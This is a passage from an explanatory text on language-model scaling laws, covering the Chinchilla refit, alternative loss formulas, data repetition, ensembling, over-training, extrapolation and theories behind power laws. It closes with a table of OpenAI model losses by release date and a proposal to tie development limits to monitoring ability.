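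The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work. As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, the rule minimizes only the training loss at a fixed training budget, and developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. The increase in loss can be small. Under the refit, the 32-billion-parameter model's loss would be only 0.007 nats above the best model's.

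### Ten times the compute

At the best split, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). This exponent is −0.178 for the refit, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this part of the loss by 0.66.

| Compute | N | D | Size term | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| 5.76 × 10²⁴ | 235 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.053 | 0.051 | 1.922 |
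| 5.76 × 10²⁵ | 766 billion | 12.5 trillion | 0.035 | 0.034 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase cuts the reducible loss by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. The total loss falls by only 2.7 percent, because most of it is the floor of 1.817.

Predicting such small differences in loss requires an accurate fit. For a model with 5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, which matches the largest equal-compute budget, the unrounded original fit predicts a loss of 2.204 and the refit predicts 2.219. For Chinchilla, they predict 1.921 and 1.974. The gap between the fits widens from 0.015 to 0.053 nats, which is as much as the refit predicts the loss would fall with ten times Chinchilla's compute.

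### How a fit goes wrong

To fit the formula, a program starts from a guess and adjusts the five constants until the total error stops falling. The error has several local minima, where every small adjustment makes the fit worse even though a better fit exists elsewhere. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore started the program from 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best result.

Their program stopped before reaching the minimum because it averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up. It was meant to stop when further adjustments brought almost no improvement, but averaging over more than 400 runs made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. One of the study's lead authors confirmed the fault after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their replication.

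The original study's uncertainty estimates had already looked suspiciously narrow. They came from a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on many random samples of the data to show how much the constants depend on the particular runs. The middle 80 percent of the bootstrap results for the exponent of N ran from 0.454 to 0.455. The refit gives a standard error of 0.018, which implies an 80 percent range about 50 times wider. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, a range as narrow as the original would have required some 600,000 runs. It was that narrow because each bootstrap fit had stopped early, close to its starting point, so all the fits gave nearly the same answer.

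Realistic intervals for the best ratio of training tokens to parameters are wide. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their fit.

Rounding causes such large errors because the exponents apply to very large numbers. At 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the data term by 13 percent. Rounding even the refit to E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37 moves the best size at Gopher's budget from 72 to 78 billion parameters. It also lowers the predicted loss by 0.010, a fifth of the reduction expected from ten times the compute. Published fits should give at least four significant digits.

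The constants also depend on how the fit penalizes errors. The usual choice is the Huber loss, applied to the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. This penalty is quadratic for errors below a threshold, here about 0.1 percent, and linear above it. A run that misses by 10 percent therefore counts about 10 times as much as one that misses by 1 percent, instead of 100 times as much with squared errors, so a few failed runs cannot dominate the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a higher threshold made the formula fit the small runs too closely and predict the larger ones badly.

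But the Huber loss also gives less weight to runs that the formula predicts poorly because the formula itself is wrong. In the original data, the formula fit the low-compute runs worse, so the high-compute runs had more influence on the result. The team gives this as one reason its parametric method recommended smaller models than its other two methods.

Outliers can still affect the fit. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded had very few tokens for their size, and some had losses up to 70 percent above those of runs with similar compute. Including them raises B from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. This change does less harm than it seems to, because a larger B and a larger β can give almost the same curve over the measured range, though the curves diverge beyond it. With the outliers included, Besiroglu and colleagues still report an optimum of about 26 tokens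 per parameter, but the constants they print for this fit give only about 6 at Gopher's budget.

A narrow range of compute makes these problems worse. When Hoffmann and colleagues separately fitted the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs, the fits to larger runs projected smaller optimal models. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the formula to only the lower-compute runs in the reconstructed data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions were clearly off, although the formula described the full set well. On their own runs, extrapolation worked up to about 20 times the compute. Chinchilla used 192 times as much compute as the largest equal-compute budget.

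Even if the fitting program runs to completion, the data may not determine the constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard procedure to four published sets of runs, then searched for other constants that fit at least as well. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training compute, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits, depending on the dataset.

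Part of this spread came from poor optimization, since the standard procedure had stopped with an error 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. But on an artificial dataset, two fits within 1 percent of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. These compute ratios are large even when the errors in loss are small, because near the floor a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a great deal of compute. The ratio is still the relevant number for a developer who wants to know how much compute a target loss will require.

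Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting a range instead of a single curve. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the formula's constants into regions and calculates the lowest error that each region could contain. It discards regions that cannot hold a good fit and subdivides the rest. This produces a range guaranteed to contain the predictions of all nearly optimal fits. The guarantee covers only the chosen formula, so the true loss can fall outside the range if the formula is wrong.

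### Formulas that predict better

Several recent alternatives drop the assumption that size and data act separately. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and proposed a formula called Farseer. At any fixed model size, Farseer is a constant plus a power law in D, like the Chinchilla formula. But its constant, coefficient and exponent all change smoothly with N, so it has nine fitted numbers instead of five. On larger or otherwise unseen combinations of size and data, its average error was 0.50 percent, against 2.68 percent for the Chinchilla formula. For a model with 25.1 billion parameters, well beyond the fitted sizes, its error was 0.47 percent.

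Farseer's formula cannot hold in the limit of large N. Its fitted constant shrinks towards zero as N grows, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly. The formula may be good for extrapolating to models about ten times larger, but it gives no estimate of the irreducible loss.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, add only one constant:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

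With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With k below 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one. The Meta team fitted k at 0.31 to 0.45 on two large sets of runs. The Chinchilla formula had described both sets very well on average but made systematic errors for models with very many or very few tokens for their size. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was closer to 1 and the new formula brought little benefit.

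The noisy quadratic system of Li and Maddison simplifies the loss to a bowl that is steep in a few directions and almost flat in most, and training to a series of noisy steps towards the bottom. A larger model can move in more directions, and a larger batch makes each step less noisy. The predicted loss has four parts: a floor, the loss from directions the model cannot move in, the loss that further steps would remove, and the loss from noise in the steps. The inputs are model size, batch size and number of steps, so unlike the Chinchilla formula, the system can also predict the effect of changing the batch size.

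The table shows average errors on held-out runs. The last two rows are approximate percentages, converted from the Huber losses that Li and Maddison report, assuming the usual threshold.

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla formula | Farseer | Skaling | Noisy quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' test of Farseer | 2.68% | 0.50% | – | – |
| Farseer data, larger models and more tokens | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% | – |
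| Meta's data, larger models and more tokens | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% | – |
| Farseer data, most expensive runs at each tokens-per-parameter ratio | 2.34% | 0.80% | 0.60% | – |
| Small Pythia-style models, up to 64 times the compute | about 5.6% | – | – | about 2.6% |
| The same models, up to 1,024 times the compute | about 9% | – | – | about 2.5% |

Each new formula does best in its inventors' own tests, which is a reason to trust those results somewhat less. When Videau and colleagues refitted Farseer, they found a large advantage in one test and almost none in another, even though they also tried Farseer's own fitting procedure. They acknowledge that the formula may simply be hard to fit. The noisy quadratic system's results come from models of up to 2 billion parameters, and its largest run used about a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

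Still, the Chinchilla formula does worse in every comparison in the table, and a close fit to the training runs does not ensure accurate predictions for held-out runs. In Li and Maddison's widest test, its error was less than a third of the noisy quadratic system's on the runs used for fitting, but more than three times as large on the held-out runs.

Barkeshli and colleagues propose replacing fixed formulas with a small neural network that learns the loss from N and D. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, this nearly halved the squared error on held-out runs. But they chose those runs at random, so most lay between runs used to fit the network, and the test is weak evidence about extrapolation. The network's parameters also have no clear meaning. Its recommended split, with exponents of 0.48 for size and 0.50 for tokens, was almost the same as the Chinchilla formula's.

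The choice of formula matters more for the fitted floor, E. On the Farseer data, E falls from 0.45 with the Chinchilla formula to 0.03 with Skaling, and on Meta's own data it falls from 1.75 to 1.14. None of the runs came close enough to the floor to distinguish a high floor from a slow decline, so the fitted E depends partly on the formula, and Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the true floor is near zero.

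Researchers also disagree about how the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute. Li and colleagues conclude from Farseer that it rises steadily, and point out that recent large models use high ratios. Videau and colleagues find that it falls in runs from the same project, both with their formula and with slopes estimated directly from the data. On their own runs, however, their formula shows it rising. The high ratios in released models do not settle the question, because developers also choose them to reduce running costs.

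A factor of ten beyond the Farseer data, the ratios recommended by Skaling and the Chinchilla formula differ about tenfold. If one is right, following the other at a fixed budget would make the model about 3.2 times too large or too small. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, an error this large at Gopher's budget would raise the loss by about 0.014 nats, which would take roughly 60 percent more compute to offset.

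## Correct the forecast for scarce data, better data and long training

The loss formula treats every training token as new text, and its constants hold only for the corpus used in the small runs. Many studies also fit it to runs near the compute-optimal split between model size and training tokens. Large training runs now often depart from these conditions. Developers reuse text because good text is running short, switch to better corpora, and train small models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal.

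### Repeated data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year web text grows by about 3 percent, while the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold. A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text again, and each complete pass through it is called an epoch.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what the extra passes are worth. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with a smaller number of effective tokens:

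D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Each further pass adds less than the one before, and even unlimited repetition is equivalent to no more than 16 times the unique data. The first few repeats are nearly as useful as new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four passes ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens for a single pass.

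Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters for four passes over 20 billion unique tokens. Three of those passes are repeats, so the exponent is −3/15 = −0.2 and D′ = 20 + 20 × 15 × (1 − 0.819), or about 74 billion effective tokens out of 80 billion processed. The values in the table come from putting such figures into the refitted Chinchilla formula.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Loss if all were fresh | Loss with effective tokens | Loss with measured penalty |
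|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 | 2.530 | 2.530 |
| 4 | 80 billion | 74 billion | 2.389 | 2.394 | 2.397 |
| 16 | 320 billion | 210 billion | 2.303 | 2.325 | 2.348 |
| 64 | 1,280 billion | 316 billion | 2.252 | 2.304 | 2.459 |

The last column uses a penalty from *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), which compared runs on repeated text with equally long runs on fresh text. The extra loss was 0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The table assumes 4.3 bytes per token. The paper's main experiments stopped at 361 million parameters and 16 passes, so the bottom entry indicates only the direction of the effect, not its size.

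Under the effective-token formula, another pass over the data never raises the predicted loss. In practice, a model trained on repeated data eventually overfits, learning peculiarities of its training text that do not recur in new text, and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in models trained for 44 passes, but left it out of the formula because they expected suitable regularization to prevent it.

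The best number of passes over the data also varies. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens, it fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. It barely changed when the unique data grew with the model. The order of the repeats matters too. Finishing all the repeats of one part of the data before starting the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though every token was used equally often.

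Studies disagree about how longer training affects the value of repeated tokens. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens keep more of their value when a run has more tokens per parameter. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which also covers paraphrased text, inferred the opposite from a fitted law. Chai and Xiong's direct measurement seems more trustworthy, because where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the fitted loss becomes a large error in the inferred amount of data.

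### A penalty for overfitting

In May 2026, two groups published laws that allow the loss to rise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens in full but add a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P·(R−1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

The penalty is zero for a single pass over the data. It grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as unique data increases. The team fitted the law to models of up to 1 billion parameters and 16 passes, then trained the configurations that the competing laws predicted would be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the effective-token law's configuration of 950 million parameters and seven passes reached a perplexity of 19.34. The new law's configuration of 2.2 billion parameters and three passes reached 17.73, a loss 0.09 nats lower.

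Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the constants in the base formula, which the earlier team had taken from the Chinchilla runs. With those constants, the formula explained only 71 percent of the variation in the earlier team's own single-pass losses. Refitting it to those losses raised the figure to 99 percent and removed the disagreement.

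The other law, from *Practical Scaling Laws*, has an overfitting term that depends on model size and unique data but not on the number of passes. The term can leave out passes because the law predicts the lowest loss reached during training, where a developer would stop, instead of the final loss. On the runs by Muennighoff and colleagues that used the most compute, which were held out of the fit, its typical error was 6.0 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for effective tokens.

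The same law can account for the relative prices of data and compute. In an example with invented overfitting constants, making data a thousand times more expensive relative to compute changed the best plan from a 4.4-billion-parameter model trained for about three passes over the data to a 210-million-parameter model trained for 1,250 passes. The numbers are only illustrative, but a team that pays experts for every example faces a very different problem from one that collects web pages.

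### Heavier regularization and ensembles

A penalty fitted to one training recipe may exaggerate the harm from repetition. Weight decay, the usual form of regularization, shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, which makes it harder for a model to memorize its training text. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. With ordinary weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay for the large models was about 30 times the ordinary value, and with tuned settings the loss kept falling as models grew.

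They then trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. The models make partly different errors, so averaging cancels some of them. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single regularized model of any size.

The headline result of Kim and colleagues is that their methods need 5.17 times less data than a tuned standard recipe. They got this figure by extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, fitting curves to the limits of other curves. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe. It had 700 times as many parameters in total as the Chinchilla rule gives for 200 million tokens.

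Running five models takes five times as much compute as running one, but distillation can recover much of the benefit in a single model. The team generated text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models and trained one new model of that size on this text mixed with the original data. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) used these methods to make a forecast in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. They first showed that, with 100 million tokens of data, the runs recommended by Lovelace and colleagues' law get worse beyond about 10¹⁸ operations. More compute should never hurt, since a developer can leave it unused, so there must be better runs than the ones the law recommends.

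The team found two. The best weight decay rises with both model size and passes, by a factor of about 1.3 when the model doubles and 1.6 when the passes double, whereas the earlier recipe had kept it fixed. They also subtracted a term for ensembling from Lovelace and colleagues' formula:

F/(N^ν·U^ε·R^ρ) · (1 − 1/M)^μ

The fraction in front is the largest possible gain from ensembling, and the bracket is the share of that gain achieved with M models. If μ is 1, two models achieve half of the possible gain and four achieve three quarters, because averaging M independent errors divides their variance by M.

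Baron and colleagues fitted the law to 25–400 million unique tokens and models of 30–398 million parameters. They then tested its recommendations on 100 million tokens, with up to 12 times the most compute used in the fit. At 10²⁰ operations, the recommendations gave a loss just under 3.20, while the older recipe never got below 3.35. As compute increased, the best model size and number of passes rose and then levelled off, and further compute went mostly into adding models to the ensemble. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also supports ensembles. On a corpus of the same size, its fitted curve for four-model ensembles lay about 0.15 nats below that for single models with the same total number of parameters.

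Chai and Xiong's fit predicts that, with 500 million unique tokens, loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and about five passes over the data, and that any further compute raises it. They used one recipe throughout, so given the results above, this limit probably reflects the recipe more than the data.

The largest claims extrapolate far beyond the experiments. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) extend their law to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations. The resulting parameter count, summed over all the models in the ensemble, is about 7,000 times the 250 billion that the Chinchilla rule gives for that much text. The compute budgets also differ greatly, because one pass with the Chinchilla-sized model would take only 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

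This extrapolation assumes a corpus 12,500 times larger than any in the experiments and a billion times the compute of the largest test. Even within the tests, the measured loss for single models with adjusted weight decay drifted above the prediction as compute grew, and eventually rose. The experiments provide good evidence for using larger models, more weight decay and ensembles on small corpora, but little evidence about the right model size for a run on trillions of tokens.

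### Long training

Over-training costs extra compute once, while the saving from running a smaller model recurs with every token it processes.

According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 36-billion-parameter model trained on 3.4 trillion. Training the smaller model takes 26 percent more compute, but it then needs half as much compute for each token it processes. Its total compute is lower after about 2.1 trillion tokens of use. Some developers train on far more tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a ratio of roughly 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

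To forecast such runs, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, rewrote the loss formula in terms of compute and the number of tokens per parameter, here called k. Since C = 6ND, a run has N = √(C/6k) and D = √(Ck/6). If α and β are equal, substituting these gives

L = E + (a·k^η + b·k^(−η))·C^(−η)

with η = α/2. Changing k multiplies the reducible loss by a constant factor but leaves the exponent for compute alone. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss therefore follows parallel lines, one for each k. With α = 0.35, training at 32 times the best ratio raises the reducible loss by about 19 percent at every budget.

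The team tested this on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three web corpora. Five small runs, which used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, were enough to predict the loss of two much larger runs. One trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens (640 per parameter), and the other trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens. Each used roughly 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined.

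Others may find this hard to repeat. Gadre and colleagues chose their small configurations from a search over 435 models and excluded a range of budgets in which the models did better than the overall trend. When *Practical Scaling Laws* refitted the Chinchilla formula to the published runs, the typical error was 3.7 percent on the held-out runs that used the most compute. The testbed also avoided repeated data, so it does not show what happens when a heavily over-trained model runs out of new data.

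Four of the five small runs had 20 tokens per parameter and the other had 320. The run at 320 is important because if every run had the same ratio, the size term and the data term would shrink together, and the fit could not separate them. Suppose all exponents are 0.35. For a model with 1 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, one fit gives a size term of 0.357 and a data term of 0.356, while another gives 0.200 and 0.513. The two fits agree for every model size at that ratio, but at 640 tokens per parameter their predictions for this model differ by 0.11 nats.

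Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, trained about 1,900 small models to study this problem. When model size and amount of data varied more independently across a set of runs, the set predicted held-out losses better in 97.3 percent of comparisons. Of the 24 published sets they checked, 13 failed their test for adequate variety, most by a modest margin. Anyone planning an over-trained model should therefore include some over-trained small runs.

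### Better data

A better corpus changes the constants in the formula. If half of a corpus is boilerplate that doesn't help a model predict the test text, removing it makes each training token worth two of the original ones. With the refitted exponent for data, this lowers the data term by 22 percent at every D. Filtering can also change the curve's slope if its benefit grows or shrinks with scale. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained over 2,000 models on 23 curated datasets to study how removing duplicates, filtering and rewriting text affect scaling (*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 2026). The safe correction is to repeat the small runs on the new corpus and refit the constants.

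Comparing corpora by the loss each model reaches on held-out text from its own corpus can be badly misleading. Web pages full of repeated menus and copyright notices are easy to predict, so cleaning a corpus can raise the loss even as the models trained on it improve. The same problem affects comparisons between studies of scarce data. Baron and colleagues reached 3.20 nats with 100 million tokens, while Kim and colleagues estimated a limit of 3.43 nats for single models with 200 million, but the teams tested on different text, so the gap does not show whose method is better. A shared test set makes the numbers comparable, but it favours whichever corpus resembles it most.

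Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress by scores on ten benchmarks instead of loss. They took a public model recipe and a public corpus from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in data was worth a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and the improvement in recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were largely independent, since the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

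The experiment is a good comparison of corpora for small models. At this budget, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives an optimum of about 260 million parameters and 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 corpus, with some 9 billion tokens, is large enough, so the 12-fold gain probably comes much more from the quality of the text than from its quantity. The benchmarks are fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice. Some recent corpora were built with filters trained to pick text that improves a model's performance, which may favour those corpora on such tests.

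Patel and Han themselves doubt that the ratio holds for large models. A large model can absorb more poor text than a small one, which has little capacity to spare. Many recipe improvements also mainly keep very large runs stable and affordable, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a developer who needs trillions of tokens may have to repeat the filtered text dozens of times, and could do better with a larger corpus of lower average quality.

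## Extend the curve and check it against larger models

Even a corrected formula has to predict runs far larger than the ones behind it. The best-known success is a forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss, and b is negative, so that loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the three constants to smaller models trained by the same method, none of which used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss landed almost exactly on the curve.

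The formula contains neither model size N nor training tokens D, so a developer cannot use it to decide how to split a compute budget between them. The Chinchilla formula reduces to this one when the developer splits every budget optimally, with c = E and b = −αβ/(α+β).

OpenAI had kept the test code out of the training data. Weights & Biases, which makes software for machine-learning teams, explains why in an account of GPT-4.5's pretraining. Training data drawn from much of the internet often includes public test questions or close variants of them, so a better score may only reflect more memorization.

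The report leaves out most of what an outsider would need to reproduce the forecast. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, hardware, and details of its data and training method. It also did not publish the values of a, b or c, or an error range for the forecast, and its chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers can see that the forecast succeeded, but they cannot refit the curve or check whether another formula would have predicted the result as well. This is also only one successful forecast, and companies seldom publish forecasts that failed.

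### How far a fit can reach

Suppose the refitted Chinchilla formula is exactly right, and a developer wants to forecast the loss of a run with Gopher's compute budget from runs that use at most a ten-thousandth of it. The table's middle column gives the true losses. The last column gives the losses from another curve with a lower floor and a smaller exponent, chosen to match the true curve at a millionth and a ten-thousandth of Gopher's budget.

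| Share of the target compute | Floor 1.817, exponent 0.178 | Floor 1.700, exponent 0.162 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.01 | 5.84 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.04 | 3.05 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.91 |

Between the two matching points, the curves differ by at most about 0.01 nats. Repeats of the same run differ by about 0.02, so a handful of runs in this range would not be enough to distinguish the curves. At the target they differ by 0.066 nats, which is more than the developer would gain there from ten times the compute. The error is 3 percent of the total loss but 42 percent of the reducible loss.

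Runs at a hundred-millionth of the budget would easily separate the two curves, if the formula still held for models that small. The smaller runs on OpenAI's chart span a factor of about a million in compute, and that range probably helped a lot in making a 10,000-fold extrapolation possible.

A developer can estimate the forecast's likely error by leaving some results out of the fit. If the small runs span six orders of magnitude in compute, fitting the lower three and predicting the upper three tests a thousandfold extrapolation. Errors that all have the same sign and grow with compute suggest that the formula is wrong, while scattered errors are probably noise. This test cannot cover the whole jump to the large run, so it also helps to train intermediate models. Training one with a hundredth of the final run's compute and another with a tenth would add 11 percent to the compute used by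 the final run. Before training each model, the developer should write down its forecast and decide how large a miss would stop the project.

I would be wary of any general rule for how far a curve can be extended.

Li and Maddison's extrapolations with the Chinchilla formula were accurate up to about 20 times the compute of their small runs, Gadre and colleagues' up to about 300 times, and OpenAI's up to 10,000 times. The three teams used different training recipes and ranges of small runs.

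A curve also applies only to the training recipe used to produce it. Ferbach and colleagues compared optimizers on training runs that varied in compute by a factor of up to about 3,000. Two newer optimizers, Muon and one version of AdEMAMix, beat the standard AdamW, but their lead shrank as the models grew. The team's own optimizer, ADANA, increased its lead until AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. A developer who ranked the optimizers only on the smallest models could easily have picked the wrong one for a large run.

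To describe these losses, the team used a broken power law:

L = a + bC^(−c) + eC^(−f)

The term with the larger exponent matters most at small budgets and shrinks faster as compute grows, so the curve becomes shallower. A developer who fitted a single power law to the early part would forecast too low a loss. The team gave every optimizer the same floor, a, which is reasonable if the floor depends on the text and not on the training method.

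### Why loss might follow a power law

A fit cannot say where its own curve will bend. An explanation of the power law might, and researchers have proposed several.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) start from geometry in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. A photograph of a face contains millions of numbers, but most of the variation between such photographs comes from a much smaller number of things, such as the lighting, the angle and the person's features. Call the number of independent ways in which the data vary d. A network with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into a number of regions proportional to N, so the width of each region is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function in each region, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The reducible loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, and therefore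 to the fourth power of the width:

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

With d = 4, doubling N halves the reducible loss. With d = 40, it removes only 7 percent.

Sharma and Kaplan found support for this relation in artificial problems, where they could vary d. It is hard to test for language because the implied d depends on which exponent one uses. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for model size implies about 53 dimensions, while the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies 11 or 12.

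On this theory, the curve should bend where the data's apparent dimension changes. A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional at scales larger than its thickness and three-dimensional at smaller ones. Similarly, returns would diminish once models became large enough to capture fine variation that smaller models missed.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose instead that a model learns separate skills, each all at once, with the most frequently needed first. They also assume that the share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(α+1). After the model has learned n skills, the remaining reducible loss comes from the rarer ones, whose combined share is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α).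 Individual skills may appear suddenly, but the loss falls smoothly because it is summed over thousands of them.

The theory also predicts how loss falls with data. If a skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the rarest skill within reach satisfies D·n^−(α+1) = constant. Then n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), so the exponent for data should be smaller than the exponent for size. The evidence for this simple form of the theory is weak. Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents of 0.076 for size and 0.095 for data, where the theory predicts 0.071 for data. In the refit of the Chinchilla data, the exponent for data is again the larger of the two, at 0.366, where the theory predicts 0.258. The original Chinchilla fit came closer, with 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data against a predicted 0.25, but that fit was faulty.

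Under this theory, the curve would bend where the skills run out or their frequencies stop following a power law. If the list of skills is finite and α is 0.35, a model that has learned a tenth of the list has 45 percent less loss left to remove than it would with an endless list. The curve would then reach its floor at a finite model size, and a fit to earlier runs would put that floor too low.

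Both theories tie the exponent to the structure of the data, but in January 2026 Barkeshli and colleagues found that loss can follow a power law even when the training data have no power-law structure. They connected 8,192 points with about 53,000 random links and generated sequences by walking from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Most points had around 13 neighbours, so no point appeared much more often than the others and there was no long tail of rare ones. When two-layer transformers were trained to predict the next step, their loss still fell as a power law toward a floor, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The squared error of an exponential fit was about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data.

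Simple counting would also produce a power law here. Suppose a learner counts how often each point follows every other point. The error in its estimated probabilities shrinks as 1/√D, and the loss depends on the square of that error, so the reducible loss is about B/D. If the learner already knew which links existed, B would be half the number of probabilities it had to estimate, or about 49,000. Its reducible loss would then be 0.05 nats after a million steps and 0.005 after ten million.

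A smooth power law is therefore weak evidence of any special structure in language, although the data can still affect the exponent. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained on text from progressively simpler language models, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. Their result does not suggest where the curve would bend for ordinary text. In the artificial task, extra parameters should stop helping once a model can store every link, but nobody has a comparable list of links for language.

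The effect of context length on the floor is easier to anticipate. Ferbach and colleagues cite research in which uncertainty about the next token falls with the length of the preceding text, T, roughly as T^(−0.12). At that rate, ten times as much preceding text would lower the uncertainty by about a quarter. Small runs that read 1,000 tokens at a time would therefore have a higher floor than a large run that reads 10,000, and putting both on one curve would require a correction.

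### Loss by release date

In November 2026, Pachocki published losses for 13 released models and one internal model. The values in the table appear in 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
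| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

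In METR's analysis of 24 November, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out the internal model and placed the break between their two lines in February 2026. The later line is 7.1 times as steep as the earlier one. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR gives a range of about 4 to 10 times, depending on the fit.

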